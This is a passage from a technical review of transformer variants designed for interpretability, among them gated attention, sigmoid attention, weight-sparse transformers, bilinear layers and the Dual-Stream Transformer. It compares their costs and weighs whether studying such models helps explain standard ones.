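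Gating gave a much smaller improvement, from 6.180 to 6.130, in a conventional model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. It also made training more stable. In a deeper version, a high learning rate made the ungated model diverge but gave the gated model its best result.

The two best gates differ by only 0.03 in perplexity, but the choice between them matters more for circuit analysis. The gate with the lower perplexity multiplies each coordinate by its own number between $W_V$ and $W_O$, so the two matrices no longer combine into one fixed OV matrix, and what the head copies depends on the query position. The simpler gate uses a single number per head, which can move to the front of the formula to give $g_i\sum_j A_{ij}x_jW_{OV}$. An analyst can then study the same OV circuit as before and read the head's level of activity from $g_i$.

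Neither gate makes attention linear. The weights still sum to one before gating, so more weight on one position still leaves less for the others, and the gate multiplies the result by another quantity that depends on the residual stream.

### Attention weights that need not sum to one

A smaller change adds a learned number $b$ for each head to the denominator of the softmax:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

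This is equivalent to an extra position with a score of $b$ and a value of zero, so it acts as a built-in sink. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a term of this kind. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) found that the term gave cleaner attention circuits in its small models and had little effect on the loss.

With this term, an amount added to every score no longer cancels. If $b$ is 0 and a head sees three tokens with scores of −4, adding 3 to each score raises their total weight from 0.05 to 0.52. Attributions of attention scores must therefore keep terms that add equally to every score, which they could otherwise discard, though these terms help explain when the head is active. The extra position might not replace the natural sink, since the first token remained the main sink in some heads of the *MiniMax Sparse Attention* models.

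Sigmoid attention calculates each weight from its own score alone, so positions don't compete. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Adding 2 to the second score raises its weight to 0.95 but leaves the first at 0.88, whereas with softmax the first weight fell. An explanation of a single score therefore also explains its weight, although the weight still isn't a linear function of the score.

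The drawback is that many small weights can add up to a large total. A head that gave 1,000 irrelevant tokens a score of 0 would add half of each token's value to the stream. It would need a bias of about −7 on every score to bring the total weight down to about 1. Qiu and colleagues did not compare their gates with sigmoid attention, though they list it among the changes that earlier researchers found promising for reducing sinks.

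### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made circuits smaller by forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every matrix, and in their sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it while every other node was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

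The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to predict the matching closing mark.

The models keep softmax and use RMSNorm. LN's centring would turn zeros in the residual stream into nonzero values, and folding it into a sparse matrix would fill in many of the missing connections. RMSNorm's learned weights only multiply existing entries, so folding them in adds no connections. RMSNorm still divides by the scale of the residual stream, and through that scale a component can affect every later component that reads the stream, even if the diagram shows few connections. But the researchers test circuits in the running model, where the scale responds normally.

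To achieve this clarity, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to approach the efficiency of dense models.

Researchers also may not be able to explain every weight, even when circuits are small. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed nonzero MLP weights one at a time and asked a language model to write a short rule for where each removal changed the predictions. They counted a weight as explained if, on new text, restoring it only where the rule applied reliably recovered at least 75% of its effect, while restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

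By this standard, they could explain 15.0% of the sampled weights in the model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in that model's dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia 70M. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a short explanation. Even when a rule describes when a weight matters, what the weight does in those cases remains unexplained.

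### Bilinear layers and attention without softmax

A bilinear layer replaces the activation function in an MLP with a product of two linear maps:

$$y=\big[(xW_1)\odot(xW_2)\big]W_3$$

Most current models already use a layer similar to a bilinear layer, but they pass one of its two branches through a nonlinear function such as SiLU. Without that function, every output is a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates. If the input $x$ is a sum of contributions, each output splits exactly into one term for each pair of contributions, as an attention score does.

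Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use this to analyze the weights without running the model on any text. They write the whole layer as a three-dimensional table of numbers and use eigendecomposition to split each output into squares of projections of the input. For example, an output that multiplies two coordinates becomes

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

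so the layer compares how strongly the input points along two directions. In toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, they found that a few such directions often captured interpretable structure.

Riggs, in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, extends the idea to attention by multiplying two query-key products and dropping the softmax. The attention weights no longer have to sum to one, and they can be negative. In models with about 500 million parameters, replacing the usual gated MLP with a bilinear one made almost no difference. With bilinear attention as well, the model needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss. It also had about 10% more parameters, and Riggs estimates the true difference at anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better. Earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 Small did much worse, possibly because Riggs used settings that others had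 tuned for softmax attention at that size.

Riggs still uses RMSNorm and also normalizes queries and keys. Accurate scales matter more for the exact decomposition of a bilinear layer than for a linear layer, because dividing a bilinear layer's input by $\sigma$ divides its output by $\sigma^2$. If a frozen scale is 10% too small, a linear layer's output is 11% too large and a bilinear layer's is 23% too large.

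### The Dual-Stream Transformer

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream into a token stream and a context stream, which sum to it. Attention writes only to the token stream, and MLPs write only to the context stream. They also restrict how heads exchange information, for example by letting heads exchange only whole vectors scaled by a single number. With this restriction, an analyst can read the connections from a small table with one entry for each pair of heads.

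The design keeps softmax and normalizes each head's section of the stream separately. A component that writes to one section can't rescale the others, but it may change its own section's scale more than it would change the scale of the whole stream, because the section has fewer coordinates.

One version keeps the token stream fixed at the original embeddings, which removes more of the problem. At every layer, each head's value vectors depend only on the token, so an analyst can calculate them, including the normalization, in advance. The queries and keys still depend on a normalized sum of both streams. This version's loss was 2.66, compared with 2.67 when attention could update the token stream.

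These results come from models with at most about 29 million parameters, trained on primary-school teaching material. The mildest restriction raised the loss by 2.5% and the strictest by 7.9%. Kerce and Fox call the baseline for these figures a standard transformer, but it already has the divided stream. In a separate test, dividing the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3%, so their recommended design probably raises the loss by closer to 6% compared with a transformer whose stream is undivided.

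There is still little evidence that training models without these parts makes analysis easier. In a restricted model, one head attended most strongly from a pronoun to the noun it referred to in 48% of cases, compared with 25% to 30% for heads in the unrestricted model. This suggests clearer specialization, but an attention pattern doesn't establish that the model uses the head to resolve pronouns.

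The table compares the designs meant for analysis.

| Design | Normalization | Softmax in attention | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | RMSNorm | Kept, with a denominator term in some models | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Bilinear MLPs and attention | RMSNorm, plus normalized queries and keys | Replaced with a product of two scores | About 4% more training data |
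| Dual-Stream Transformer | A separate LN for each head's section | Kept | 2.5% to 7.9% higher loss, plus about 3% for the divided stream |

### Whether such models are worth studying

Purpose-built models let researchers test a method in cases where they can check its answer. If direct logit attribution or a transcoder gives misleading results in TinyModel, normalization can't be the reason. Researchers can also use a circuit with a dozen nodes to make predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models measures how deeply Python lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the earlier tokens. Because softmax weights sum to one, a longer list should dilute the signal. As Gao and colleagues predicted, the model failed to close long nested lists correctly.

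The usual objection is that deployed models have the standard parts and may work differently. In a model designed for readability, computation can also be hidden somewhere unexpected, as may have happened in the networks with softmax linear units. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the dilution mistake on long lists, which is some evidence against the first concern, but one shared error doesn't show that the circuits are the same.

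To connect the two kinds of model more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with learned maps between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on the endings of Python statements had a weaker effect. The dense model in these tests had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

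Riggs answers the objection differently, arguing that people could deploy the readable models themselves. A small model for one task might be worth a loss in general ability if its users could verify how it worked. Researchers would first have to explain such a model, and exact algebra alone hasn't yet made this easy.

Developers also change the standard parts for their own reasons. Gated attention improves perplexity and stability, and Alibaba has since used it in its Qwen3-Next models. Results about heads that can switch off may therefore become more relevant to deployed models, and methods for dealing with sinks less relevant. But developers have no reason to prefer the changes that help analysts. The gate with the best perplexity prevents the value and output matrices from being combined into one fixed OV matrix. The recent open models described earlier still use LN or RMSNorm, even though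 DyT matches their performance and made a 7-billion-parameter Llama about 8% faster.
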